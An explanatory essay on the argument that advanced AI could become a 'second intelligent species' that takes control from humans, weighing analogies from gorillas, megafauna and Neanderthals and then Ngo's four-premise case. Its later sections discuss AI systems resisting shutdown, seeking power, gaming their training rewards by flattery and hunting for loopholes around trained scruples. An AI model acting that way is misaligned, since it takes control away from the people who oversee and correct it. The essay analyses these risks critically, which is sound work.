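# The risk of creating a second intelligent species, and how to reason about remote prospects with high stakes

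## What does it mean to introduce a second intelligent species?

The phrase "second intelligent species" refers to artificial intelligence (AI) that would rival or exceed humans in the abilities that let them control the world, such as planning, science, engineering and persuasion. It appeared on 9 August 2014 in "Clever cogs", The Economist's review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that machines much more capable than people would be very hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of their own goals. The reviewer thought that much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still found it valuable. The reviewer wrote that the implications of putting a second intelligent species on Earth were "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking", even if the prospect of anyone doing so seemed remote.

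That sentence claims that the consequences would be very large and that people should think hard about them now, although the event looks remote. Five years later the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, quoted the line as a classic example of British understatement, but he ended the quotation at "hard thinking" and left out the clause about remoteness. The shorter version is easier to agree with, because hardly anyone denies that an enormous event deserves thought if it is coming. People disagree about how much thought it deserves if it may never come, or may come only after everyone now alive is dead.

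### From Turing to the gorilla problem

The worry is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1951) raised it in a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. After arguing that a suitably programmed computer could count as a brain, he turned to the reasons people dislike the idea. A thinking machine might think better than we do, and even if people kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. Turing compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. He said that hardly anyone disputes that possibility in theory, but nobody worries about it because people have lived beside pigs and rats for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", because if it came at all, it would almost certainly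 come within a thousand years.

Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) starts from that passage. Together, Turing's two talks describe a wait of unknown length followed by a quick change.

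The mathematician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism for the quick change. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, traces a first version to 1959, but the well-known statement dates from 1965. The neuroscientist Christof Koch quoted it in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's book for Scientific American. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them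 how to keep it under control.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is often cited for its proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but the rest of the paper was hopeful. Good thought it would be dangerous not to build such a machine, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

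Turing's pigs and rats were animals that might one day overtake us. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) puts humans in the animals' place. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. In Bostrom's account, humans have one advantage that gorillas lacked, the chance to make the first move.

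The fable at the front of the book is about wasting that move. In *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, a flock decides that life would be easier with an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, the elder, sends out scouts for an egg or an abandoned owlet. Another sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that finding an egg will be difficult enough, and that taming can wait until they have raised one. The flock flies off to search, leaving two or three birds to work on taming. They soon discover that Pastus was right that the problem is exceedingly hard, especially with no owl to practise on. Bostrom does not say how the story ends. Unlike the gorillas, who never chose to have human neighbours, the sparrows are choosing to bring in an owl, so they can decide whether to learn taming first.

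Most people now know the comparison by Russell's name for it, the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as quoted in the Cato Institute's review, describes the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In the later essay, Russell argued that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that humans are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concluded that humans will then have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. This is the second species argument, which holds that humans would lose control of their future to more capable AI, as other animals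 lost control of theirs to humans. Critics object to the inference from animals to machines on several grounds, and some defenders of the conclusion think it holds without the animal comparison.

### What "species" means here, and what it doesn't

Calling AI a second intelligent "species" compares it to humans in one respect. Humans were newcomers with greater abilities who ended up deciding what happened to every other species, and the question is whether AI could do the same. AI is plainly not a species in the biological sense.

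AI systems share no ancestry with animals. Humans share almost 98 per cent of their genes with gorillas (Campanella, 2024) and none with an AI system. An AI system has not inherited the hunger, fear or desire for status that humans got from their ancestors, although it may pick up some of these patterns from the human writing on which companies train it. This counts equally against assuming that AI would want to dominate and against assuming that it would have any fellow feeling.

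AI systems also differ from animals in that they can be copied. An animal population grows by births over generations, while a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as it has computers for, starting the same day. A population of AI systems could therefore grow far faster than any animal population. But copying also lets people test the same system thousands of times before they rely on it, which no one has been able to do with an animal.

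People also build and train AI systems, which gives them what Bostrom calls the first move, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would care about. The sceptic Yorick Wilks (2019) drew a hopeful conclusion from this in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. He observed that most human religions have worshipped the creator of humanity without asking how intelligent the creator was, and asked why a superintelligence should not feel the same about its own creators. His suggestion is at least as speculative as the scenarios he was attacking, but it does show how little we can learn from the gorillas' experience about something humans make on purpose. Russell answers this kind of optimism by arguing that people are bad at stating completely and correctly what they want, and that a very competent machine pursuing a badly stated objective is enough to create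 the danger. AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse is called misaligned.

Finally, AI depends on chips, power stations and data centres that people build and repair. Gorillas had no comparable control over anything early humans needed. Turing considered the possibility of switching machines off but did not put much weight on it. Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine would act to keep itself running, even with no desire to survive for its own sake, because it cannot finish its task if it is switched off. AI's dependence on people is still a real difference from the gorillas' case, though it may not last.

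Some people would not use the word "species" for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which they say both utopian and dystopian writing tends to do. They regard AI as a tool, like electricity and the internet, and think people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, the comparison with gorillas is misleading. The disagreement is partly about what people will build and how much they will hand over to it, so a choice of words cannot settle it.

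Russell rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will reach the human level and then pass it. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the opposite is true of a chess program. He argues that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes humans, and that by the time a system is general enough to compare with people, it will already be far ahead in many respects. The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this has not helped them much. The abilities that matter when considering a second intelligent species are the ones that bring control.

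### Three meanings of "remote"

A remote prospect may be improbable, far off in time, or hard to imagine. In ordinary life these tend to occur together, and people shift from one meaning to another without noticing. But a prospect can be remote in one of these senses without being remote in the others.

A ticket in tonight's lottery has one chance in many millions of winning the jackpot. The win is improbable, but it would be only hours away, and anyone can picture it in detail.

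Russell gives an example of a risk that is distant but not at all improbable. Writing in 2019, he imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He says nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build.

In July 1945, very few people outside the Manhattan Project could have imagined a single bomb destroying a city, but those inside it considered this likely, and it happened a few weeks later.

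Much of the argument about AI confuses how far off a problem is with how unlikely it is. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is persuasive because it implies both that the problem is a long way off and that it will probably never arise, since nobody is likely to move billions of people to Mars. Russell replied that when to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. He also pointed out that people are already putting money and talent into building more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without working out what anyone would breathe there.

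Turing had been more careful. He left the probability open with "if it comes at all", and his thousand years described only the timing. Estimates of timing can also be less informative than they sound. John McCarthy, one of the pioneers of the field, said in a 1977 interview that he expected human-level AI to take "five to 500 years". That range is too wide to call the event either near or far off.

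People invoke the third meaning, "hard to imagine", less openly, often by calling something "science fiction". Wilks says that Bostrom's book is much closer to science fiction than to a technical study of AI. He also doubts that humans are any good at estimating or dealing with huge, very unlikely events, given how badly they have handled much more likely ones such as global warming. His doubt seems fair, but it applies to everybody's estimates, including a sceptic's confidence that the probability is very low.

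### Credence, expected value and existential catastrophe

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different credences. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Russell credits the seventeenth-century theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld with proposing that people should choose the action with the highest expected value.

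Suppose that 10,000 people live below an old dam, and the local engineer's credence that it will burst this year is one in a thousand. If it bursts, everyone dies. The town also has a road junction where five people die every year, and it can afford to make only one of the two safe this year. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 from the dam and 5 at the junction, so a town that goes by expected value repairs the dam. In 999 cases out of 1,000, it will look foolish afterwards, because the dam would have held anyway and five people died at the junction. If the engineer's credence were one in ten thousand, the expected deaths from the dam would fall to 1, and the town should fix the junction instead. The right choice depends on a probability that the engineer can estimate only roughly, even with the records of other dams. We have no such records for estimating the risk of creating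 a second intelligent species.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the chance of one. Wilks complained that Bostrom's book never defines the term, and took it to mean extinction. The broader meaning matters here because a species can survive and still lose control of its future. Gorillas are not extinct, but they have lost any say over how much forest there will be. If humans survived on similar terms, that would be an existential catastrophe under the broader definition, even if no one had died.

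Such a loss would fall on everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. Most ways of valuing it therefore make it enormous, so even a small probability of it means a large expected loss. Philosophers disagree about whether expected loss should decide what people do. Some writers also do not estimate the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, describe the future they consider the median outcome but say they have not tried to quantify probabilities.

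### How capable AI is in December 2026

When the Economist review came out, impressive AI systems each did one thing. A year later in Scientific American, Koch listed software that matched faces to passports, learned to play Atari games or drove a car on the open road. He warned that these successes obscured how far away general AI remained. By general AI he meant the intelligence of an ordinary person, who can drive, talk about almost anything, often in more than one language, serve on a jury and plan for retirement. As late as 2022, Russell called the language understanding of the best systems brittle and often parrot-like, and thought that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs.

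Those descriptions no longer fit. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI systems that can converse on almost any subject in many languages. The strongest systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. In one of Bostrom's 2014 illustrations, a machine turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to solve that same problem. Nothing like that happened, though the methods for aligning and monitoring such systems remain imperfect.

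Of the three meanings of "remote", distance in time has changed the most. Turing allowed a thousand years and McCarthy up to five hundred, and both timescales now seem out of place. Capable AI is also easier to imagine now that anyone can talk to it, although a world in which such systems hold the power is about as hard to picture as it was in 2014. Probability is more complicated because two events are uncertain. The Economist's reviewer called the arrival of a second intelligent species remote, but did not say how likely humans were to lose control once it had arrived. Progress since 2014 is highly relevant to the first question but much less directly relevant to the second, on which forecasters still disagree widely.

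## What does the rise of humans show about living beside a cleverer species?

The second species argument treats human history as evidence about AI. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 page from a research group that collects arguments about AI's future, sets it out in three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
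2. So if another "species" turns up whose cognitive abilities exceed ours, control of the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what could have made that future worthwhile will be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

The middle step is the weakest. It turns an explanation of one case into a general rule. It also moves from a loss of control to a loss of value, which follows only if the newcomers want something very different from what humans want. The AI researcher Richard Ngo included this missing condition in his 2020 version of the argument, which AI Impacts quotes. He wrote that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth if AI systems "don't want to obey us".

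The philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims less for the argument. His version has one premise, that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a simple picture that makes a conclusion easy to feel. When he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, he often says something like this, such as that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Whether that feeling is a good guide depends partly on what happened to the animals that lived beside humans.

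### Did intelligence put humans in charge?

Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but they don't dominate moths in any obvious sense. AI Impacts lists this among the objections to the argument, along with the calculator, which is better at sums than any human but controls nothing. Both examples count against the rule that the cleverer party always dominates. A defender of the argument needs only a weaker claim, that a large enough lead in the right abilities brings control. People, unlike elephants, can drain a marsh or spray a field with insecticide. But only one living species has ever had such a lead, so we can't learn from animals how large it has to be or exactly which abilities it must include.

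A more serious objection is that humans owe their power to culture. People communicate, store what they learn in writing and tools, and build on it, and this may matter more than any individual's brain. The chronology supports this. According to dates compiled in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, only a few hundred thousand people may have been alive 70,000 years ago, and farming began roughly 10,000 years ago. More than eight billion people are alive today. Someone born 70,000 years ago probably had much the same brain as someone born today, but had no crops, metal or writing. If individual brainpower were enough, it is hard to see why this growth took so long.

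However, AI systems have these advantages too. Companies train them on a large part of what humans have written, so they start with much of our accumulated knowledge. Thousands of copies can work on one problem, and an improvement to one copy can go to all the others without years of schooling. Shared knowledge and cooperation may explain human power, and AI may end up with more of both than we have.

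I think this reply succeeds, but it changes what to worry about. Much of the power of human culture lies in laboratories, factories, bank accounts and governments, and a brilliant person with no access to any of these has little power. If the cultural explanation is right, AI's power would depend on how clever it is, but also on what people connect it to and how much they let it run, and people can still change those decisions.

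### What happened to humanity's neighbours

The clearest case of harm is the loss of the largest land animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the extinctions of roughly the past 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Giant ground sloths disappeared, as did many relatives of the elephant and rhinoceros. Plants, insects and small vertebrates lost very few species. No other extinction event of the past 66 million years was so heavily biased towards large animals.

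Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause of the extinctions and that climate had little to do with them, but acknowledge that the subject remains controversial. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) had reached a similar conclusion from country-by-country records of large mammals, though Svenning also co-wrote that study. For Australia, *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* compared 659 fossil ages with climate records. The extinctions did not follow changes in the climate, and the large animals were gone about 13,500 years after people arrived.

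That is more than twice as long as the whole of written history. Probably no generation of hunters noticed that they were wiping out a continent's giant animals, let alone planned it. They also did it without farms, cities or science. This limits how much the cultural explanation can reassure us, because humans could do irreversible damage long before they had most of the culture that now makes them powerful.

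The Neanderthals look like a closer parallel, since they were intelligent, tool-using people. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. But nobody knows whether human intelligence caused the Neanderthals to disappear about 40,000 years ago.

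Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, argued that Neanderthals and modern humans lived in similar environments and that modern humans out-competed the Neanderthals. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, used population models to show that the Neanderthals' small numbers alone might have been enough to cause their extinction. Small populations suffer from inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and runs of bad luck, and in these models the Neanderthals could die out even if they were as intelligent as us and faced no competition. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* offers a gentler explanation, in which small groups of modern humans kept arriving and gradually absorbed the Neanderthals.

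Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers, mostly specialists, to rate possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Small population size scored highest, averaging 4.44. The social advantages of modern humans averaged 3.19 and their cognitive advantages only 2.19, although individual ratings for cognition ranged from 0 to 6.

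New genetic evidence weakens one part of the favoured explanation, the idea that slow genetic decline helped cause the Neanderthals' extinction. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, studied DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during roughly the last 12,000 years before the extinction. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and the best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent inbreeding. A sparse population could still have died out through bad luck. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, found that the Neanderthals' range had already shrunk once and then expanded again from about 65,000 years ago, well before modern humans spread across Europe. The Neanderthals may have been vulnerable even without modern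 humans, so I would give their extinction very little weight as evidence about AI.

Gorillas, which gave Russell's problem its name, still survive. *The Precarious Existence of Critically Endangered Gorillas* (Levy, 2026) gives estimates of 150,000 to 250,000 western lowland gorillas, fewer than 6,800 eastern lowland gorillas, and 200 to 300 Cross River gorillas on the border of Nigeria and Cameroon. The causes of decline include forest clearing, mining, farming, disease and the trade in bushmeat. Apart from the poachers, most of the people responsible wanted timber, minerals or fields and had no interest in the gorillas living there.

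Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports 1,063 mountain gorillas from censuses in 2015 and 2018, and preliminary results from a new count show an increase. A Ugandan wildlife official partly credited a scheme that shares gorilla tourism income with people living nearby, giving them a reason to want gorillas around. But eastern lowland gorillas, which belong to the same species, have declined substantially over the past two decades, according to the Jane Goodall Institute of Canada's *Hope for the eastern gorilla* (2026). Much of the difference comes from what people did in each place. This fits Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas depends on humans, and it shows that such dependence can also benefit the weaker species. Similarly, Svenning and colleagues report that growing public tolerance has helped wolf numbers in Europe rise by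 more than 1,800 per cent since the 1960s.

Cattle show that a species can grow in number while losing control over its life. The Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survives only in its domesticated form. There are now more than a billion domestic cattle in the world, but people decide where they live, which of them breed and when they die. If humans ended up in that position under AI, it would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, even if there were more of us than ever and we were well fed.

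### Would AI need humans?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that the comparison gets biology wrong. They were writing after prominent AI researchers signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023. They write that species depend on one another in a web, rather than forming a ladder with the cleverest at the top, and that natural selection often favours cooperation between them. Species can also cause extinctions without being intelligent. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe that this contributed to a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants, died out.

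The example of the plants does show that a species can cause extinctions without being cleverer than the species it wipes out. But it isn't comforting, because the plants changed the air that other species depended on simply by spreading, without hostility or plans. Someone who fears the side effects of a huge machine economy more than a deliberate attack could use the same example.

The essay goes on to say that when one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat. The authors argue that AI can't currently do any of these by itself. Their reasons depend heavily on people still doing the physical work:

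| Route to extinction | Why Richards and colleagues rule it out for now | What would change if machines ran production |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for resources | People supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks | AI would no longer need people as suppliers, and might want the same land, water and power |
| Hunting and over-consumption | AI cannot physically hunt people, and would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction | Automated factories might be able to produce weapons as well as other machines |
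| Changing climate or habitat | People decide how much AI infrastructure to build | Machines could expand it, so human decisions would no longer set the limit |

Richards and colleagues accept the first row. They write that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were superfluous and kill us if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and the supply chains between them were all automated. They think this is a long way off because robotics advances much more slowly than software, which can be copied almost instantly. They also expect people to have chances to intervene at each major step. For now, AI still depends on people to build and maintain its physical infrastructure. But the forecast looks less secure than it did in 2023, because AI systems now do a good deal of engineering and research, and can help design robots.

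Until then, the authors expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. They think a superintelligent AI would see that it needs humans, much as humans need the plants that make oxygen, and would try to preserve us. The comparison is not very reassuring, because humans clear forests despite needing plants, and grow the few species they find useful. An AI that needed human labour might need only some humans, doing certain jobs. Its reason to protect them would also end once it had a substitute. Engines replaced most working horses on farms and in cities within a few decades.

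Two species can also depend on each other while the more capable one makes the decisions. Bees and cattle are useful to humans but have no say in how humans treat them. Mutualism is therefore a better reason to expect humans to survive than to expect them to stay in control.

### Could general intelligence shorten a species' life?

The comparison so far has assumed that general intelligence is good for the species that has it, which Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, questioned in an August 2026 paper. He judges species by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and they show no sign of general intelligence. He cites research finding that mammals with larger brains are more likely to be at risk of extinction, because large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.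 In past mass extinctions, small bodies, varied diets and wide geographic ranges helped animals survive, but he finds no evidence that intelligence did.

Klotz's main argument, which he calls the "existential risk paradox", is that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture, and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. The understanding of genetics that lets people cure diseases also lets them make worse ones, and he expects any general intelligence acting in the real world to face the same problem.

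If Klotz is right, solving alignment would not be enough. An AI that wanted what its makers wanted could still change the world in ways that nobody, including the AI, could predict, and it might reach dangerous capabilities much faster than humans did. A second intelligent species might also be as short-lived as he fears humans will be, so humans could lose control to a successor that then destroyed itself. Klotz wants AGI developers to have to show that the risks are manageable, but he does not call for a ban.

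The evidence about survival times is weak. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, many of them extinct, whereas *Homo sapiens* is a single species. It would be fairer to compare two groups. Klotz acknowledges that the evidence is also biased because we notice the ancient lineages that survived and overlook those that didn't. The finding about brains and litter sizes doesn't carry over to machines.

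The paradox is harder to dismiss, because people have built the weapons. The best reply is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view, and answers that humans have so far created dangers faster than they have learned to control them. That may be true of the last century, but one century is very little evidence.

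Even if Klotz is right about all of this, it would not refute the second species argument. A species that doesn't last long can still do enormous harm to others. Humans have existed for a tiny fraction of the time that horseshoe crabs have, yet most of the largest land mammals are already extinct.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike gorillas, humans can foresee a possible rival, argue about what to do, and decline to build or use it. For now, we also supply everything it runs on. How much this power to choose helps us depends on who is choosing. Campanella, writing for Project Syndicate, says that humans risk creating a machine that outsmarts them "not by accident, but by design", and he also describes developers racing for breakthroughs and market share. Competing companies may together build something that none of them would have chosen to build alone.

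Other differences make our position worse than the gorillas', and the most important is speed. Humans drew ahead of gorillas over millions of years, while AI companies release better systems within months and can copy them immediately. Past extinctions of large animals suggest that speed matters. These extinctions were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia but nearly total in Australasia. A long-standing explanation is that African animals had time to adapt because they evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, whereas people arrived in Australia already able to hunt. If that is right, humans facing a rapid rise of AI would be more like the Australian animals.

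AI's physical needs also differ from ours. Gorillas and humans both need clean water, breathable air and moderate temperatures, so people who look after their own environment protect some of what gorillas need. Machines need electricity and cooling, and could do without almost everything that keeps us alive. Another difference is that people are already handing work and decisions to AI because it is useful, whereas gorillas never put humans in charge of their affairs.

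We can't derive a probability from this history. There is only one well-documented case of a generally intelligent species rising to dominance, and it involved animals with drives that AI may not share. The Neanderthals can't serve as a second case while the cause of their disappearance is disputed. Counting the many species that humans have left alone doesn't help much either, since nobody knows whether we would be more like the moths, which are among those species, or the ground sloths, which died out after humans arrived.

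The rise of humans shows that species can lose control of their future to a more capable newcomer, even one that mostly had no plan to take it. Animals' strength did not save them, and usefulness saved some of them only on human terms. It would therefore be a mistake to feel safe merely because nobody intends to replace us, or because AI needs us at the moment. The comparison doesn't show whether AI will want things that conflict with what humans want, or be able to get them. That requires an argument about goals and power, which might hold even if the comparison with animals failed completely.

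## Does the danger follow without the comparison to animals?

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets out an argument of that kind. Ngo kept the name "second species argument", but none of his four premises mentions an animal:

1. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than humans, meaning much better at using general thinking skills to understand the world.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals over long periods.
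3. By default, those goals will be misaligned with what people want.
4. Autonomous, misaligned AI of this kind would gain control of humanity's future.

The conclusion needs all four premises. People could probably outwit and stop a hostile AI that was no cleverer than they are. A brilliant AI without large goals would finish its task and stop. If an AI wanted what people want, its power would benefit them. If it couldn't turn its abilities into control, people could contain it.

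The comparison with gorillas is mostly about intelligence and control. It assumes that AI will have large goals, because humans had what Ngo calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". It leaves out the premise that AI's goals will be misaligned with ours. Unlike gorillas, AI developers are trying to shape those goals, so the argument needs a reason to expect them to fail.

Ngo was most confident that people will build superior AI, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned. He was least confident that AI would have large-scale goals in the first place. Each of these judgements assumes that the earlier premises in the list are true. (Carlsmith later put numbers on a similar chain of premises and multiplied them.)

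### Will AI be much more intelligent than people?

An AI system is easy to copy, far easier to alter than a person, and doesn't have to fit inside a skull. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo imagined 10,000 of the best scientists thinking a thousand times faster than normal, so that they got through 500 years of thought in six months. He conceded that they would find it harder to deal with the outside world, which would not speed up with them.

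In 2020 many people doubted that AI would ever work at a human level across many fields. Now the doubt is more about which kinds of work it can do. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes one test in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Agents have to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They can now complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks.

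Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object that most such tests use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When their project asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The objection matters here because success is also hard to verify in much of what gives people power, such as running an organisation or judging whom to trust.

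The same researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly. AI also shows signs of getting better at AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had in mid-July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Weakness at open-ended work is a good reason to expect superior AI later than the test scores suggest, but rejecting the premise altogether would require a reason to think the weakness will last.

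### Why would an AI have goals?

Ngo treats having goals as a matter of degree. A system is more goal-directed if it plans, judges its plans by their consequences, adapts when they fail, and takes account of consequences distant in space and time. By this standard a chess program has a goal, but a very small one, since its plans cover only moves on the board.

Companies train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more common. On a long task, such as repairing a fault in a large program, the best attempts tend to be those where the system made a plan, noticed that it was failing and tried something else. Training strengthens these habits whether or not anyone set out to make an agent.

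Training may also produce goals that are broader than anyone intended. Suppose a company trains an AI to run simulated shops and scores it on profit after one month. An AI with the goal "make a profit this month" would score the same as one with the goal "make a profit", because every simulation stops after a month. An AI that had learned the broader goal would still be pursuing it ten years later.

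The best objection is that very capable AI need not be an agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler in which advanced AI consists of many separate services. One might translate documents and another might design circuits, and each would stop when it finished its job. Together they could do an enormous range of work without any single system pursuing goals of its own. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers have been ambivalent since the field began about whether they were making tools for human purposes or autonomous intelligent beings.

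Companies have already built AI agents that pursue goals, because customers will pay more for an AI that does a whole job than for one that needs instructions at every step. But an agent that spends two days on a programming job has only a two-day goal that somebody else gave it, which is very different from having plans for the next century. Ngo worried that his own arguments about AI goals might rely too much on treating machines like people, although he saw no clear way to think about generally intelligent systems without doing some of that.

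### How goals could go wrong

People's wishes are complicated, and developers have only crude ways of putting them into a machine. *The technical alignment problem* distinguishes two kinds of failure. In specification gaming, the developer rewards the wrong thing. A company that trains a customer-service AI on satisfaction ratings may end up with one that flatters customers. In goal misgeneralisation, the developer rewards the right thing, but the AI learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

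Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an AI to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. It had kept its abilities but was using them for the wrong goal. Nothing in the original training could have revealed this, because reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin.

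Today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can usually tell what a person would want, including things the person forgot to mention. This makes one part of this worry seem weaker, the early fear that a machine would cause disaster by taking every instruction literally. But an AI can know what people want without caring about it, much as a con artist understands his victims.

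Another hope is that developers won't have to get an AI's goals exactly right if they can train it to refuse certain actions whatever the benefits, as a scrupulous person refuses to lie even for a good cause. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes this idea seriously but describes the problem of the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an AI that also has long-term aims might look for the plan closest to the forbidden one that its scruples still allow. The scruples would also have to hold the first time they really mattered, in situations unlike those in training.

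A mistaken goal could still be a concern even if it sounded harmless, like "invent a better solar cell", because of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Money and computers would help an AI invent a better solar cell, prove theorems or sell shoes. Staying switched on would also help with all three, which is Russell's point about the off switch.

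Turner, Smith and colleagues gave a mathematical version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simple example, suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks all ten outcomes at random, one of the nine will rank highest in 90 per cent of cases, so the AI will usually prefer to keep running. With *N* outcomes available to a running system, the proportion is *N*/(*N* + 1), which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

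The argument's weak point is the assumption that goals are chosen "at random". Developers influence which goals an AI has, and they can train it to accept being switched off. An AI whose only goal is to book a flight would also gain almost nothing by fighting its owners, and could lose a good deal. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* allows that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. The case for instrumental convergence is much stronger if an AI's goals are large and long-lasting, but that is the premise Ngo trusted least.

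### Recklessness in the 2026 incidents

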